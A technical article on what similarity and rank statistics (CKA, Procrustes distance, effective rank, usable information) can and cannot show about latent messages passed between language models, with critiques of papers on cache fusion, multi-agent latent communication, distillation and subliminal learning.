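Let *z* be the list of target values, and let *K* and *L* be the Gram matrices of two centered representations of the same inputs. Harvey and colleagues choose the readout weights that give the largest inner product between the output and *z*, minus a penalty for large weights. Apart from a constant factor, the output is *Kz* for the first representation and *Lz* for the second. Their agreement on this target is:

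agreement = (*Kz*) · (*Lz*)

The average agreement between the two representations over many targets is Σ *K*ᵢⱼ*L*ᵢⱼ, the numerator of linear CKA. Linear CKA is this average divided by the geometric mean of each representation's average agreement with itself.

Penalizing the size of a readout's output instead of its weights gives canonical correlation analysis (CCA). The readout can then use low-variance directions as easily as high-variance ones. With this penalty, the normalized average equals the mean squared canonical correlation for representations of equal width with linearly independent columns.

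Both results assume that the target values of different inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, as if a coin flip decided each input's label. Real variables rarely behave this way. For example, many questions tend to have similar answers for two passages about the same city. Harvey and colleagues outline a version for targets that vary smoothly across inputs, but leave a full study to later work. A researcher who already knows which variable matters can skip the average and compute (*Kz*) · (*Lz*) for that target alone.

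The average can be high even when the readouts disagree completely on one variable. In the earlier example with a CKA of 0.988, the readouts agree on the topic but have nothing in common on the answer. Readouts can also agree without being accurate. If neither the sender's states nor the receiver's states contain the answer, both readouts miss it in the same way, and CKA can still be 1.

A linear readout can also miss information that a state contains. Suppose a state has two columns, each independently 1 or −1, and the target is their product. The target is uncorrelated with both columns, so a linear readout recovers nothing about it, although a small neural network could compute it.

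### The Procrustes bound

Procrustes distance gives a stronger guarantee. Let *P* be the distance between two representations, each rescaled to a total squared length of 1, and let *D*² be the average squared difference between their readouts' outputs. Harvey and colleagues prove that:

*P*⁴/*R* ≤ *D*² ≤ (4*P*² − *P*⁴)/*R*

*R* is the participation ratio of the difference *K* − *L*, computed from the absolute values of its eigenvalues. It measures how many directions the difference spreads over, and its minimum is 2.

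A small Procrustes distance therefore guarantees that the readouts agree closely on average. If *P* is 0.2, *D*² is at most 0.08, while the largest possible value is 2. The reverse inference depends on *R*. For the same average difference of *D*² = 0.02, the bounds give:

| Participation ratio of the difference | Possible Procrustes distance (maximum 1.41) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 to 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.77 to 1.19 |

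When the difference spreads over 100 directions, each direction barely changes the average readout, but together they put the two sets of points far apart. The guarantee still concerns an average over uncorrelated targets, so two representations can match closely under Procrustes even if they differ in one small direction that encodes a fact.

### Maps that keep all the information

Mutual information measures a representation's content by how much knowing the representation reduces uncertainty about a variable, without reference to geometry. Processing the representation cannot increase this mutual information, and invertible maps leave it unchanged.

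The geometric statistics can change greatly when one column is multiplied by 100, as in the earlier example. If a representation has 50 uncorrelated columns of equal variance, this rescaling lowers the effective rank, computed from squared singular values, from 50 to 1.05. The CKA between the original and rescaled representations is 0.14.

In a network with two linear layers, the second layer can undo any invertible change to the first layer's output. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, used this freedom to find weights that solved a task perfectly while the hidden states, plotted as points, formed the shape of an elephant. The similarities between the hidden states for different inputs then had no relation to the task.

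Networks that must tolerate noise in their weights have much less freedom in how they represent their inputs. Braun and colleagues also show that among solutions with the smallest total squared weights, the training data determine the Gram matrix completely. Tolerance to noisy inputs and good performance on new data do not have this effect. Two networks may therefore have similar representations because both are robust to weight noise, not merely because they compute the same function.

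Yamins and Nayebi argue that hard tasks also limit how much networks can differ. They prove that if a linear map plus a constant relates two networks' states at two adjacent layers, and the task uses every unit in the earlier layer, then the units in that layer must match one to one, up to rescaling. They conclude that the choice of similarity measure matters little for hard tasks. The theorem requires networks with little unused capacity, which excludes the duplicated features that drove CKA towards 0 in their other example. A latent message need not meet that requirement.

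In transformers, information can survive large changes in geometry. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, given random starting weights and standard training, different prompts lead to different final hidden states with probability 1. In billions of comparisons on six language models, they found no two prompts with the same state.

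The final state is computed from the states at each earlier layer, so the full set of states at any layer also determines the prompt. This includes the middle layers, where a first-token vector with a very large norm can push effective rank close to 1. A fall in effective rank between layers therefore does not show that the model has lost information about its prompt.

Nikolaou and colleagues also wrote an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from one layer's states. At each position, it tries candidate tokens until one reproduces the observed state. It requires the model's weights and the states at all positions, and rounding the model's numbers to low precision can break the guarantee of a single correct answer. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that even with this guarantee, computing the answer efficiently is difficult.

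### Noise and capacity

Noise can destroy information that an invertible map would keep, because rounding and compression disturb a message's numbers and can erase small differences. Claude Shannon's capacity formula gives the most information that independent directions can carry through Gaussian noise:

capacity = Σ ½ log₂(1 + *s*ᵢ/*N*) bits per vector

Here *s*ᵢ is the variance of the signal along direction *i*, and *N* is the variance of the noise in each direction. With *N* = 1, three messages have these capacities:

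| Signal variances | Effective rank | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 255 | 1 | 4 bits |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 2 bits |
| 63.75, 63.75, 63.75, 63.75 | 4 | 12 bits |

The single direction carries up to twice as much information as the four weak ones. The last message has the same total variance as the first, but spreading it over four directions triples the capacity. Higher effective rank can therefore indicate higher capacity, but only when the total variance and the noise are comparable. Effective rank does not depend on overall scale, so it cannot be used to check whether they are. The last two messages have the same effective rank, but their capacities differ by a factor of six.

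Algebraic rank limits capacity. With *r* directions and a total signal variance of *S*, capacity is at most (*r*/2) log₂(1 + *S*/(*rN*)). Rank also limits linear readouts, which can produce at most *r* linearly independent patterns across inputs.

Effective rank cannot replace *r* in the capacity bound. In the example with 50 columns, stretching one column lowered the effective rank to 1.05. If each column starts with variance 1 and noise of variance 1 enters after the stretching, the capacity rises from 25 to 31 bits. Inserting 1.05 into the bound would give only about 7 bits.

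A single vector can carry a great deal of text. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) placed one vector in front of a frozen language model and trained the vector until the model could reproduce a chosen text with at least 99% of tokens correct. For Llama-3.1-8B, this worked for texts of up to 1,568 tokens, and for up to 792 tokens of random words, which the model could not guess from context. Yet a message consisting of one uncentered row has an effective rank of 1 whatever it contains.

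Kuratov and colleagues optimized a new vector for each text, which ordinary senders do not do. They note that trained compressors can usually store at most about ten tokens per vector without loss. Even the best optimized vectors carried only about 4,900 bits, or 1.2 bits for each of their 4,096 numbers, which take up 16 bits of storage each.

### Perfect agreement without content

Some training methods reward an encoder for producing the same representation from different versions of an input. They also push the representations towards an isotropic Gaussian distribution, which has equal variance in every direction and therefore the highest possible effective rank. Santoso, Fadil and colleagues (2026), in *Isotropic Yet Undecodable*, prove that an encoder can do both perfectly and retain no information about the content:

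1. Each input contains the content *C*, a random Gaussian vector *U* that is unrelated to *C*, and some noise.
2. Two versions of the input share *C* and *U* but have different noise.
3. The encoder outputs *U* and discards everything else.

The two representations are identical, so their CKA is 1 and their Procrustes distance is 0. Their distribution is exactly isotropic and Gaussian. *C* can be read off the input, but no readout of the representation can predict it better than chance.

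The construction shows that such an encoder can exist, but not that training would produce one. With a finite set of texts, a deterministic encoder can only approximate the Gaussian distribution, though as closely as desired. Santoso and colleagues also prove that if one version is the clean content itself, the encoder cannot lose all the content unless it gives every input the same output. An encoder that avoids total loss may still give the same output for some texts that a receiver needs to tell apart.

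### The same information with a different rank

In a second result, Santoso and colleagues change how easily a readout can use information while preserving all of it. Two independent factors each occupy one direction of a representation. Rescaling these directions loses no information because it is invertible, and the total variance stays at 2. The readout is ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on the squared weights. With a penalty strength of 1, the error for a target that equals one factor is 1/(*variance* + 1)², where *variance* is the variance along that factor's direction.

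| Variances of the two directions | Effective rank | Error for the first factor | Error for the second factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 and 0.2 | 1.38 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| 1.2 and 0.8 | 1.96 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Raising the effective rank makes the first factor harder to read and the second easier. The effect on a mixed target depends on how much of its squared weight is on the first factor. A higher rank reduces the error unless that share exceeds about 93% near the top row of the table, or about 65% near the middle row.

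High effective rank also has an advantage in this model. Equal variances give the lowest error on the worst possible target, so they are a sensible choice when nobody knows what a receiver will need. The differences in error depend on keeping the penalty fixed, and they vanish as the penalty approaches zero.

### Equal ranks and unequal recall

Santoso and colleagues trained encoders to turn misspelled or otherwise corrupted text into a sequence of vectors. They trained one encoder, PL0, to match its own representation of the clean text, and another, PL2, to predict the characters of the clean text. After they averaged each sequence into one vector, the effective rank was 15.76 for PL0 and 15.82 for PL2.

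To test for content, the researchers used the vectors of each corrupted text to search for its clean original among 40,000 candidates. When they supplied the correct text length, the original ranked first for 13.5% of texts with PL0 and 98.8% with PL2. They also trained a speech generator on the frozen vectors. A speech recognizer transcribed the generated audio with a word error rate of 99.2% for PL0 and 21.5% for PL2.

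Other encoders in the study had very different ranks and nearly the same recall. The recall figures below come from a harder version of the search, in which the encoder had to predict the text length:

| Encoder | Effective rank, averaged vectors | Effective rank, individual vectors | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| PL0 | 15.76 | 15.76 | 6.3% |
| PL1, character prediction without a geometric penalty | 4.79 | 9.72 | 97.3% |
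| PL2 | 15.82 | 33.04 | 98.8% |
| PL4, character prediction without a reward for agreement | 83.59 | 126.10 | 99.3% |

The ranks of PL0 and PL2 match only for averaged vectors. With individual vectors as rows, the ranks are 15.76 for PL0 and 33.04 for PL2. But PL1 has the lowest rank by either method and still far outperforms PL0, so changing the rows would not make rank a reliable guide.

Each encoder was trained only once, and PL0 and PL2 differ in several parts of their training, so the comparison does not isolate one cause. High recall also doesn't mean that PL2 preserved every character, since its own output layer reproduced only 12.6% of texts exactly. In a more controlled experiment with reversible corruption, encoders trained to predict characters had nearly perfect recall, while those trained for agreement had recall below 1%.

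Evidence from other networks is mixed. In *Style or Content?* (2026), effective rank and participation ratio stayed close to 1 across a series of style classifiers, while how well a probe could recover content changed greatly. *Masked and Predictive Self-Supervised Pretraining for Brain MRI* (2026) found that effective rank ordered encoders differently than disease detection performance did.

*On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the effective dimension of the final layer was the best predictor of accuracy after accounting for model size. Networks with higher values tended to be more accurate, although some of the paper's informal arguments favor lower values. Effective dimension and accuracy may also have a common cause. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026), which studied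 the matrix that converts final hidden states to token scores, attributes both high effective rank and good performance to favorable training settings.

### Simple features take up most of the variance

Rank and CKA give more weight to directions with more variance, but variance does not always reflect importance. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to report two features of its input, one that a linear rule could compute and one that required a complex nonlinear rule. The network learned both perfectly, and its last layer read both in the same way. In the states just before that layer, the linear feature accounted for more than 50% of the variance and the nonlinear one for about 5%.

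If each feature occupies one direction with these shares in two networks, the easy feature contributes 100 times as much to the numerator of CKA as the hard one. RSA gave misleading results in the experiments for a similar reason. A network trained on both features looked very similar to one trained only on the easy feature, and very different from one trained only on the hard feature. Networks trained on several hard features looked less similar to one another than to networks that had learned only easy ones.

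This gap arises partly because networks learn easy features first, and training on the hard feature first narrowed it. Networks can also compute a nonlinear feature through different intermediate computations that no linear map can convert into one another, so two networks may represent the same feature differently. In a latent message, a conclusion that took the sender several steps of reasoning could therefore account for much less of the variance than the topic does.

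Homomorphic encryption, an extreme case, allows a computer to calculate with encrypted numbers and get an encrypted result without decrypting anything. Each step follows the original computation exactly, but someone without the key sees no useful pattern in the numbers. Lampinen and colleagues use it to show that a system can compute with a feature that no simple readout can find.

They do not conclude that analyzing representations is pointless. The easy features did affect the networks' behavior, and some of the similarity between networks came from shared computations. Homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, which hints that ordinary networks face pressure towards simpler formats. Ignoring variance would not solve the problem, because many low-variance directions are only noise.

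A similarity score also reveals little about how a network uses its content, and networks that match on one set of inputs can behave differently on others. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, trained networks to recognize handwritten digits and pushed the neurons of some of them to specialize in particular digits. On clear images, CKA between a modified network and an ordinary one was 0.976, the same as between two ordinary networks, and accuracy was about the same. But on heavily blurred images, the modified networks averaged 28.2% accuracy and the ordinary ones 31.8%.

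### Usable information

Shannon's mutual information counts encrypted content in full, while a linear readout misses much that a receiver could use. Usable information lies between these extremes. It depends on a predictive family, which is the set of readouts available to an observer. For content *C* and representation *Z*:

usable information = (lowest prediction error for *C* without *Z*) − (lowest prediction error for *C* with *Z*)

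Both terms use the average log-loss of the best predictor in the family. In the earlier example, where the target is the product of two columns, the representation has 0 bits of usable information for linear readouts and 1 bit for small neural networks. Processing the representation, for example by decrypting it, can increase usable information but not mutual information.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) proposes defining similarity in terms of usable information. Two representations are functionally similar for a task if neither adds usable information about the task to what the other already provides. They are representationally similar if neither adds usable information about the whole input. Both definitions depend on the predictive family, the set of functions an observer can use, so two representations can differ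 for an observer limited to rotations but be equivalent for one that can apply any linear map.

They measure functional similarity by stitching, which means training a small layer to convert one network's states into a form the rest of another network can use. The score is the accuracy with the converted states divided by the second network's normal accuracy. Stitching has to work in both directions, because a representation that contains everything in another may also contain more. For representational similarity, they measure how much of each representation's variance the other can reconstruct and take the lower of the two scores.

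Almudévar and Ortega tested these ideas on 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image models. As the reconstruction score approached 1, high functional similarity became almost certain. But many pairs with low reconstruction scores performed the same task equally well. Functional similarity on a task with 100 classes nearly always implied similarity on 20 broader categories derived from those classes.

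In fully connected networks, CKA closely tracked the reconstruction score for rotations and uniform rescaling, with an *R*² of 0.94. This correlation does not prove that CKA measures usable information. The experiments included no transformers, and every comparison was between networks of the same general type. The theoretical guarantee also requires lossless reconstruction. A score of 0.95 leaves 5% of the variance unexplained, and that 5% could include the answer.

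For a latent message, the natural predictive family is whatever the receiver can compute, together with any adapter. This defines precisely what it means for the message to contain information, but testing for a particular fact requires examples with known answers. Santoso and colleagues divide a readout's log-loss into uncertainty already present in the input, information that the representation lost, and shortcomings of the readout. A low loss means that all three are small, but a high loss can come from any of them. Replacing the message and observing the receiver's answers directly tests whether the message's content affects them.

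### Which inferences hold

| Observation | Inference | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Algebraic rank is *r* | Linear readouts can produce at most *r* independent patterns across inputs | Holds |
| An invertible map connects two representations | They contain the same information | Holds, although a given receiver may be able to use only one of them |
| A readout recovers the content on new inputs | The content is present | Holds, if the readout could not have guessed it from something else |
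| CKA is high | Linear readouts give similar outputs | Holds on average, for uncorrelated targets and penalized weights |
| Procrustes distance is small | Linear readouts give similar outputs | Holds on average, for normalized representations and uncorrelated targets |
| Linear readouts give similar outputs on average | Procrustes distance is small | Holds if the Gram matrices differ along only a few directions |
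| Effective rank is higher | The message has more capacity | Can hold if total variance and noise are equal |
| Effective rank is higher | A readout makes smaller errors | Depends on the target; equal variances are best for the worst target, at a fixed penalty and total variance |
| One representation can reconstruct another | It supports the same tasks | Holds if the reconstruction is lossless and the receiver can apply the map |
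| Effective rank is higher | The message contains more content | Fails |
| Effective ranks are equal | The messages contain equal amounts of content | Fails |
| Effective rank falls between layers | The model has lost information | Fails |
| CKA is high | A particular fact reached the receiver | Fails |
| CKA is low | The content differs | Fails |
| A readout fails | The content is absent | Fails |

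## Reading published measurements of caches and latent messages

Several papers use effective rank, CKA or cosine similarity to support claims about what one model passes to another. To check such a claim, a reader needs to know which matrix the researchers measured, which formula they used, and what the result would have been if no specific content had passed between the models. Papers often omit this last comparison.

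### How Cache-to-Cache combines two caches

In Cache-to-Cache, the sender and the receiver read the same question, and each builds its own KV cache. A trained network called a fuser then modifies the receiver's cache:

1. It pairs the tokens by re-encoding each receiver token with the sender's tokenizer. If this gives several sender tokens, it uses the longest.
2. It pairs the layers from the end, matching the last layer with the last, the second-to-last with the second-to-last, and so on.
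3. For each pair of layers, it joins the two caches side by side and passes them through a projection layer and a layer that mixes their features.
4. It rescales the result for each head, with weights that depend on the input.
5. It adds the result to the receiver's own cache, unless a trained gate for that layer is closed.

Fu and colleagues trained only the fuser, using the receiver's next-token prediction error. Adding to the receiver's cache worked much better than replacing it with the projected cache. Average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests was 20.7% with replacement, 44.9% with addition, and 48.0% with addition and gates.

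### The rise in rank after fusion

Fu and colleagues measured effective rank with Qwen3-4B as the sender and Qwen3-0.6B as the receiver. They used Roy and Vetterli's original formula, with unsquared singular values.

| Cache | Sender | Receiver before fusion | Receiver after fusion | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keys | 539 | 388 | 395 | +1.8% |
| Values | 689 | 532 | 560 | +5.3% |

They conclude that fusion enriches the receiver's semantics and injects the sender's knowledge. Other results in the paper make this plausible. In one experiment, a model read worked examples before a question, and the researchers deleted the examples' cache entries before it answered. Accuracy rose from 58.4% without the examples to 62.3% with a cache of the same length, so the entries for a question can hold useful information from elsewhere. Fusion also raised the receiver's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a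 science test, from 41.0% to 54.5% with Qwen2.5-0.5B as the sender.

But the rank could also rise if the fuser added something unrelated to the question. The earlier matrix has singular values of 10, 5, 2 and 1. Adding random numbers along one new perpendicular direction, with a singular value of 1, raises its effective rank from 2.97 to 3.44, or 16%, although the addition makes up less than 1% of the total squared length. With squared singular values the rise is only 4%, so the formula that Fu and colleagues chose is especially sensitive to small additions.

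The missing control is a measurement of the rank after fusion with a mismatched cache, one the sender built from a different question of the same length. If the rank of the values again reached about 560, the increase would not be evidence that the sender's understanding of the original question had enriched the cache. A mismatched cache might even produce a higher rank, because its directions could overlap less with the receiver's. This control is especially important because Cheng and colleagues detected no example-specific transfer through the released fuser.

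Fu and colleagues ran a related control for accuracy, in which the sender was a second copy of the receiver and so had no additional knowledge. Average accuracy on the four tests was 41.5% for a receiver fine-tuned without a sender, 46.4% with the identical sender and 48.0% with a different one. About three quarters of the gain over fine-tuning alone therefore didn't require a different model. Measuring the rank with the identical sender would show how much of the increase in rank also occurs without a different model.

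The averages may also hide differences between layers. For analyses of this kind, the researchers trained the fuser on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and fusers trained this way kept about 53% of their gates open on average. A layer with closed gates keeps its original cache, so an average over all layers understates the change in the others. In the paper's layer-by-layer plots, the values gain rank mainly in early layers and the keys mainly in late ones.

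### Overlap between LatCom's agents

LatCom (Zhang et al.) interprets a low joint rank as evidence of redundancy between messages. It tests three copies of Qwen3-4B acting as math, science and code specialists, and computes effective rank from squared singular values, first for each agent's 40 latent steps and then for all 120 steps stacked together. The last two columns below are reference points derived from the individual ranks.

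| Dataset | Math, science, code | Joint rank | If directions were identical | If directions were disjoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 7.6, 10.3, 9.6 | 15.6 | 9.1 | 27.3 |
| ARC-Easy | 7.3, 9.8, 9.1 | 14.8 | 8.7 | 26.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 8.0, 10.8, 10.0 | 16.3 | 9.5 | 28.6 |

The reference points assume that the three trajectories have equal energy (the same total squared length). If their directions are disjoint, the entropy of the stacked matrix is the average of the three entropies plus ln 3. The joint rank is then three times the geometric mean of the individual ranks, which for GSM8K is 3 × (7.6 × 10.3 × 9.6)^(1/3) = 27.3. If the trajectories use the same directions in the same proportions, the joint entropy is the average of the three, which gives a joint rank of 9.1. The individual ranks differ, so the proportions can't be exactly the same, and a realistic minimum for the joint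 rank is between 9 and 10.

Zhang and colleagues report that the joint rank is 43% lower than the sum of the individual ranks, which is 27.5. Complete overlap would make it 67% lower rather than 100%. The result therefore indicates partial overlap, with the joint entropy about halfway between its values for no overlap and complete overlap. Running one agent for 120 steps would show how much of the joint rank comes from having more rows.

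### Did a shared mean cause the overlap?

On GSM8K, the cosine similarity between agents was 0.605 to 0.771 before centering and 0.061 to 0.069 after it, so the agents' vectors share a large mean. That mean could account for the joint rank. If half of each trajectory's energy lay along one mean direction shared by all three agents, and everything else were disjoint, the joint rank would be 9.1 × √3 = 15.7, almost exactly the reported value. The redundancy would then be a single direction, and the parts of the messages that vary would not overlap.

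This explanation works only if the researchers did not center the data before computing rank. They mention centering only for the cosine, but judging from their numbers, they seem to have centered for the other measures too. If the raw cosine is an average over steps and the vectors have similar lengths, a value of 0.771 for the science and code agents means that at least one agent's vectors have 77% or more of their energy along their mean. A matrix with 40 rows and a direction that dominant can't have an effective rank above about 4, yet the reported ranks are 10.3 and 9.6. The CKA for this pair would probably also exceed 0.9 without centering, but it is 0.508.

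Either Zhang and colleagues centered the data for all three measures, or the vectors have very uneven lengths. If they centered each agent's data, the shared mean can't explain the low joint rank, and the case for real overlap is stronger.

A centered cosine below 0.08 is consistent with that overlap, because the cosine compares the agents only at matching steps. Suppose one agent's steps are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and another's are (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The cosine is 0 at every step, but the agents use the same two directions equally and their CKA is 1.

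### A baseline for LatCom's CKA scores

The CKA scores on GSM8K were 0.600 for math and science, 0.559 for math and code, and 0.508 for science and code, with the rows matched by step number. With 40 rows and 2,560 columns, unrelated data with equal variance in every direction would have a CKA of 0.985. This baseline is far too high for LatCom, whose trajectories vary along few directions. For centered data, the average CKA over all possible shuffles of the steps can be calculated exactly from the measured participation ratios:

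average shuffled CKA = √(PR(*X*) × PR(*Y*)) / (*n* − 1)

The participation ratio is never larger than the effective rank from squared values, so the baseline for the science and code agents is at most √(10.3 × 9.6)/39 = 0.25, and it is lower for the other two pairs. If the data were centered, all three scores are well above chance, so the small number of steps doesn't explain them.

Shared timing might still explain the overlap, so the analysis also needs a comparison between agents that worked on different problems. If CKA stayed near 0.5 and the joint rank near 15.6 for such agents, the overlap would reflect how Qwen3-4B takes latent steps in general, not duplicated work on a particular problem.

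LatCom's compression results are some separate evidence of redundancy. The system converts the three trajectories into a fixed number of learned vectors. Accuracy on GSM8K was 89.8% with 64 vectors, 88.5% with 16 and 80.2% with 8. The drop below 16 seems to fit a joint rank of 15.6, but this may be a coincidence, because the learned vectors don't have to preserve the original directions.

### The same formula with the opposite meaning

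Du, Dong and Ning (2025), in *Latent Thinking Optimization*, use the same unsquared formula as Fu and colleagues but interpret a higher effective rank as noise. They studied Huginn-3.5B, a model that applies one block of layers 32 times before producing an answer. Each pass gives a "latent thought", a matrix with one row per output token. On math and programming problems, thoughts that led to correct answers had a lower effective rank than those that led to wrong ones. They attribute this difference to better noise reduction.

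The paper also reports the matrix entropy of the same thoughts. Correct thoughts had higher entropy, which the researchers interpret as richer information. But this entropy is the logarithm of the effective rank computed from squared singular values. The researchers therefore interpret a higher effective rank as more information when the singular values are squared and as more noise when they are not.

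The two results can both be correct, as this constructed example shows:

| Singular values | Share of the largest direction | Entropy (squared values) | Effective rank (unsquared values) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 10, five of 4 | 56% | 1.40 | 5.5 |
| Two of 10, twenty of 1 | 45% | 1.21 | 12.6 |

The first matrix differs from the second in the same ways that Du, Dong and Ning found correct thoughts to differ from incorrect ones, including the larger share of the main direction. The second matrix's twenty small directions raise its unsquared rank, so incorrect thoughts may also have more small directions than correct ones. These would not necessarily be noise, since the SciQ experiment described earlier found that small directions can be essential for accuracy.

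Answer length is another possible cause, because longer outputs have more rows and so can have a higher rank. The comparison also pools all problems in each dataset, so incorrect thoughts come disproportionately from hard problems. Comparing correct and incorrect answers of equal length to the same problem would remove both effects. The data for this exist, because the model gave both kinds of answer to 1,654 of the math problems and 179 of the programming problems.

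The paper's best evidence that latent thoughts contain information about correctness comes from a trained classifier. Its area under the ROC curve was close to 1 on the math problems and about 0.8 on the programming problems, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. The classifier used the full sequence of thoughts, so its success doesn't validate either reading of effective rank. Both this paper and Cache-to-Cache interpret whichever direction of change accompanied better answers as favorable.

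### Teachers and students in distillation

Models can also pass information through training. In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher's outputs or hidden states, and what it learns ends up in its weights.

Fang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-MOPD*, trained one student with 1.5 billion parameters to combine the skills of three teachers of the same size and origin. Before training, CKA between the student and each teacher was high through most layers, with larger differences near the output, but their abilities differed much more. The student scored 29.2% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, while the math teacher scored 56.5%. On a set of logic puzzles, the student scored 24.6% and the logic teacher 52.8%.

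The models therefore had high CKA through most layers despite a roughly twofold difference in performance. The scores were still useful for comparing layers. Fang and colleagues matched hidden states only in the last three blocks, where the models differed most, and also trained the student on the teachers' token predictions. The student reached 50.8% on AIME and 52.4% on the logic puzzles, compared with 47.9% and 51.5% when the same combined method matched all 28 blocks.

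Small differences in cosine similarity between caches can matter, even when the score is close to 1. In a test by Deng and colleagues, a receiver could use a shared cache whose cosine similarity to its own was 0.9994. At 0.9933, its accuracy was indistinguishable from that in the control, where the cache came from a passage with the answer masked.

*OPRD* (2026) measured how many directions a teacher and a student share. The researchers ran Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-1.7B on the same responses, found the teacher's main directions of variance, and trained a linear map to predict the teacher's position along them from the student's states.

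| Teacher directions included | Cosine similarity after mapping |
|---|---|
| 8 | 95% |
| 32 | 94.1% |
| 256 | 87.9% |
| 2,048 | 77.0% |

The paper concludes that eight dimensions are enough to capture the shared structure. The decline in similarity shows that the student's states predict the teacher's large directions better than its small ones. But cosine similarity gives large directions more weight, so 95% agreement on eight of them does not show whether the models share the details needed for a particular answer. Fitting the same map to mismatched responses would show how much agreement to expect by chance.

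Both studies took these measurements on frozen models before distillation, so the scores measure the models' initial similarity rather than anything that training transferred.

### Traits passed through unrelated data

In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, a student model acquires a trait from data that seem unrelated to it. For example, researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats and have it write sequences of numbers. A student that starts from the same base model and trains on those numbers often comes to prefer cats too. Researchers know which trait should transfer and can measure whether it did, so subliminal learning is a good test of whether geometric statistics track transfer.

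In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) computed the effective rank of the change in the student's weights, defined as the participation ratio of the squared singular values. They trained the students with low-rank adaptation, which limits each weight change to a fixed number of directions, and in some cases added a penalty on large weights (L1 or L2). Transfer is the percentage of answers that expressed the preference. For the last column, they kept only the largest direction of the change to each weight matrix.

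| Direction limit and penalty | Effective rank | Transfer | Transfer with one direction kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128, none | 36.6 | 0% | 1% |
| 128, L1 | 21.0 | 80% | 71% |
| 128, L2 | 1.4 | 78% | 72% |
| 256, L1 | 44.8 | 71% | 38% |
| 256, L2 | 1.6 | 79% | 82% |

The student in the fourth row acquired the preference despite having the highest rank in the table. This contradicts the idea, suggested by the first and third rows alone, that a low rank causes transfer. In another experiment, with a preference for owls and a million examples, a student whose weights could all change freely had an effective rank of 1,938 and a transfer rate of 86%.

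The last column is more informative than the rank, because Feng and colleagues changed the student and measured its behavior again. Their results show that one direction per matrix can carry most of a simple preference, even when the full change spreads over many more directions. Each row comes from a single training run, so small differences between rows may be random.

Cosine similarity can also miss a transfer. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) gave teachers a preference for an animal, either by writing it in the prompt or by adding a steering vector, a fixed vector representing the animal, to the hidden states at one layer. They then compared the average change in each student's hidden states with that vector. In students of steered teachers, cosine similarity peaked sharply at the layer where the teacher was steered. Students of prompted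 teachers showed no such peak at any layer, although the Llama 3.1 8B students in this group chose the target animal almost 100% of the time.

Even a similarity close to zero can accompany a large effect if it persists through training. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) studied a small network that learned to classify handwritten digits by imitating a teacher's extra outputs, which had no connection to the digit labels. The student reached an average accuracy of 55%, compared with about 10% for guessing. At each training step, the researchers compared the direction of the student's weight update with the direction that would most improve digit classification. The average cosine was only 0.0075, but it was positive on 78% of steps, so small improvements could accumulate. Measuring the same cosine for a student and teacher that started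 from different weights would show how far 0.0075 is from chance.

A positive result can also leave open what the student acquired. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that studies of preference transfer have used teachers that like the target, such as an animal, so their results cannot show whether the student acquires the teacher's preference or only the concept behind it. Training a student on data from a teacher that dislikes the target would help distinguish the two.

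## Testing whether the receiver uses the transferred content

A message can contain information that the receiver doesn't use. Measuring the message alone can't rule this out, so researchers replace the message and check whether the receiver's answers change.

### Signaling without listening

*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe et al., 2019) distinguishes two conditions for communication. Positive signaling means that an agent's messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. Positive listening means that a message changes another agent's behavior.

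Lowe and colleagues found signaling without listening in a simple game. Two small neural networks see a table of payoffs, send each other a symbol, and then each choose an action. The payoffs change every round. The researchers measured signaling as the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action. In the smallest game this was 0.202, and it was still 0.198 when, throughout training, they replaced every message with a random symbol before the other agent saw it. The original messages could not have influenced the other agent, so the agents had not learned to send them because they were useful.

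The signaling was a side effect of the network design. Each agent used the same hidden layer to choose its action and its message, and this layer learned to group situations by the action they required. Messages therefore reflected the planned action even when the message output was untrained (0.171). With separate networks for actions and messages, the value fell to 0.028.

Latent messages are even more likely to show signaling because they consist of the sender's hidden states or cache, which nearly always depend on what the sender has read. But signaling does not guarantee communication, as the survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) notes.

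### Designing the test

A test of listening for latent messages has four steps:

1. Choose a task that the receiver cannot do without the sender's information.
2. Run the receiver with the true message and with several replacements of the same size, keeping its prompt and settings the same.
3. Subtract the accuracies, to separate the effect of the content from the effect of receiving any message at all.
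4. If a difference is close to zero, use an equivalence test to find out how large an effect the data rule out.

The choice of task matters because a receiver that can read the source material needs little of the message. Chen and colleagues had Qwen3-4B pass its cache to a copy of itself and zeroed all but 10 of the cache's 288 groups of keys and values. When the receiver could also read the problem, its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, was 88.3%, compared with 91.7% for the full cache. When the receiver could not read the problem, its accuracy stayed low even with 150 groups kept.

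Cheng and colleagues built a suitable task from random strings. The sender reads four invented facts, such as "invyqqz keeps signal word zevrlel", and the receiver has to say which of four names goes with a given word. The strings are new for each example, so the receiver can't know them from training, and guessing gives 25%. They compared these messages:

| Message | How to make it | What it keeps |
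|---|---|---|
| True | Use the sender's message for this example | Everything |
| Mismatched | Use the sender's message for another example | A realistic form, with the wrong content |
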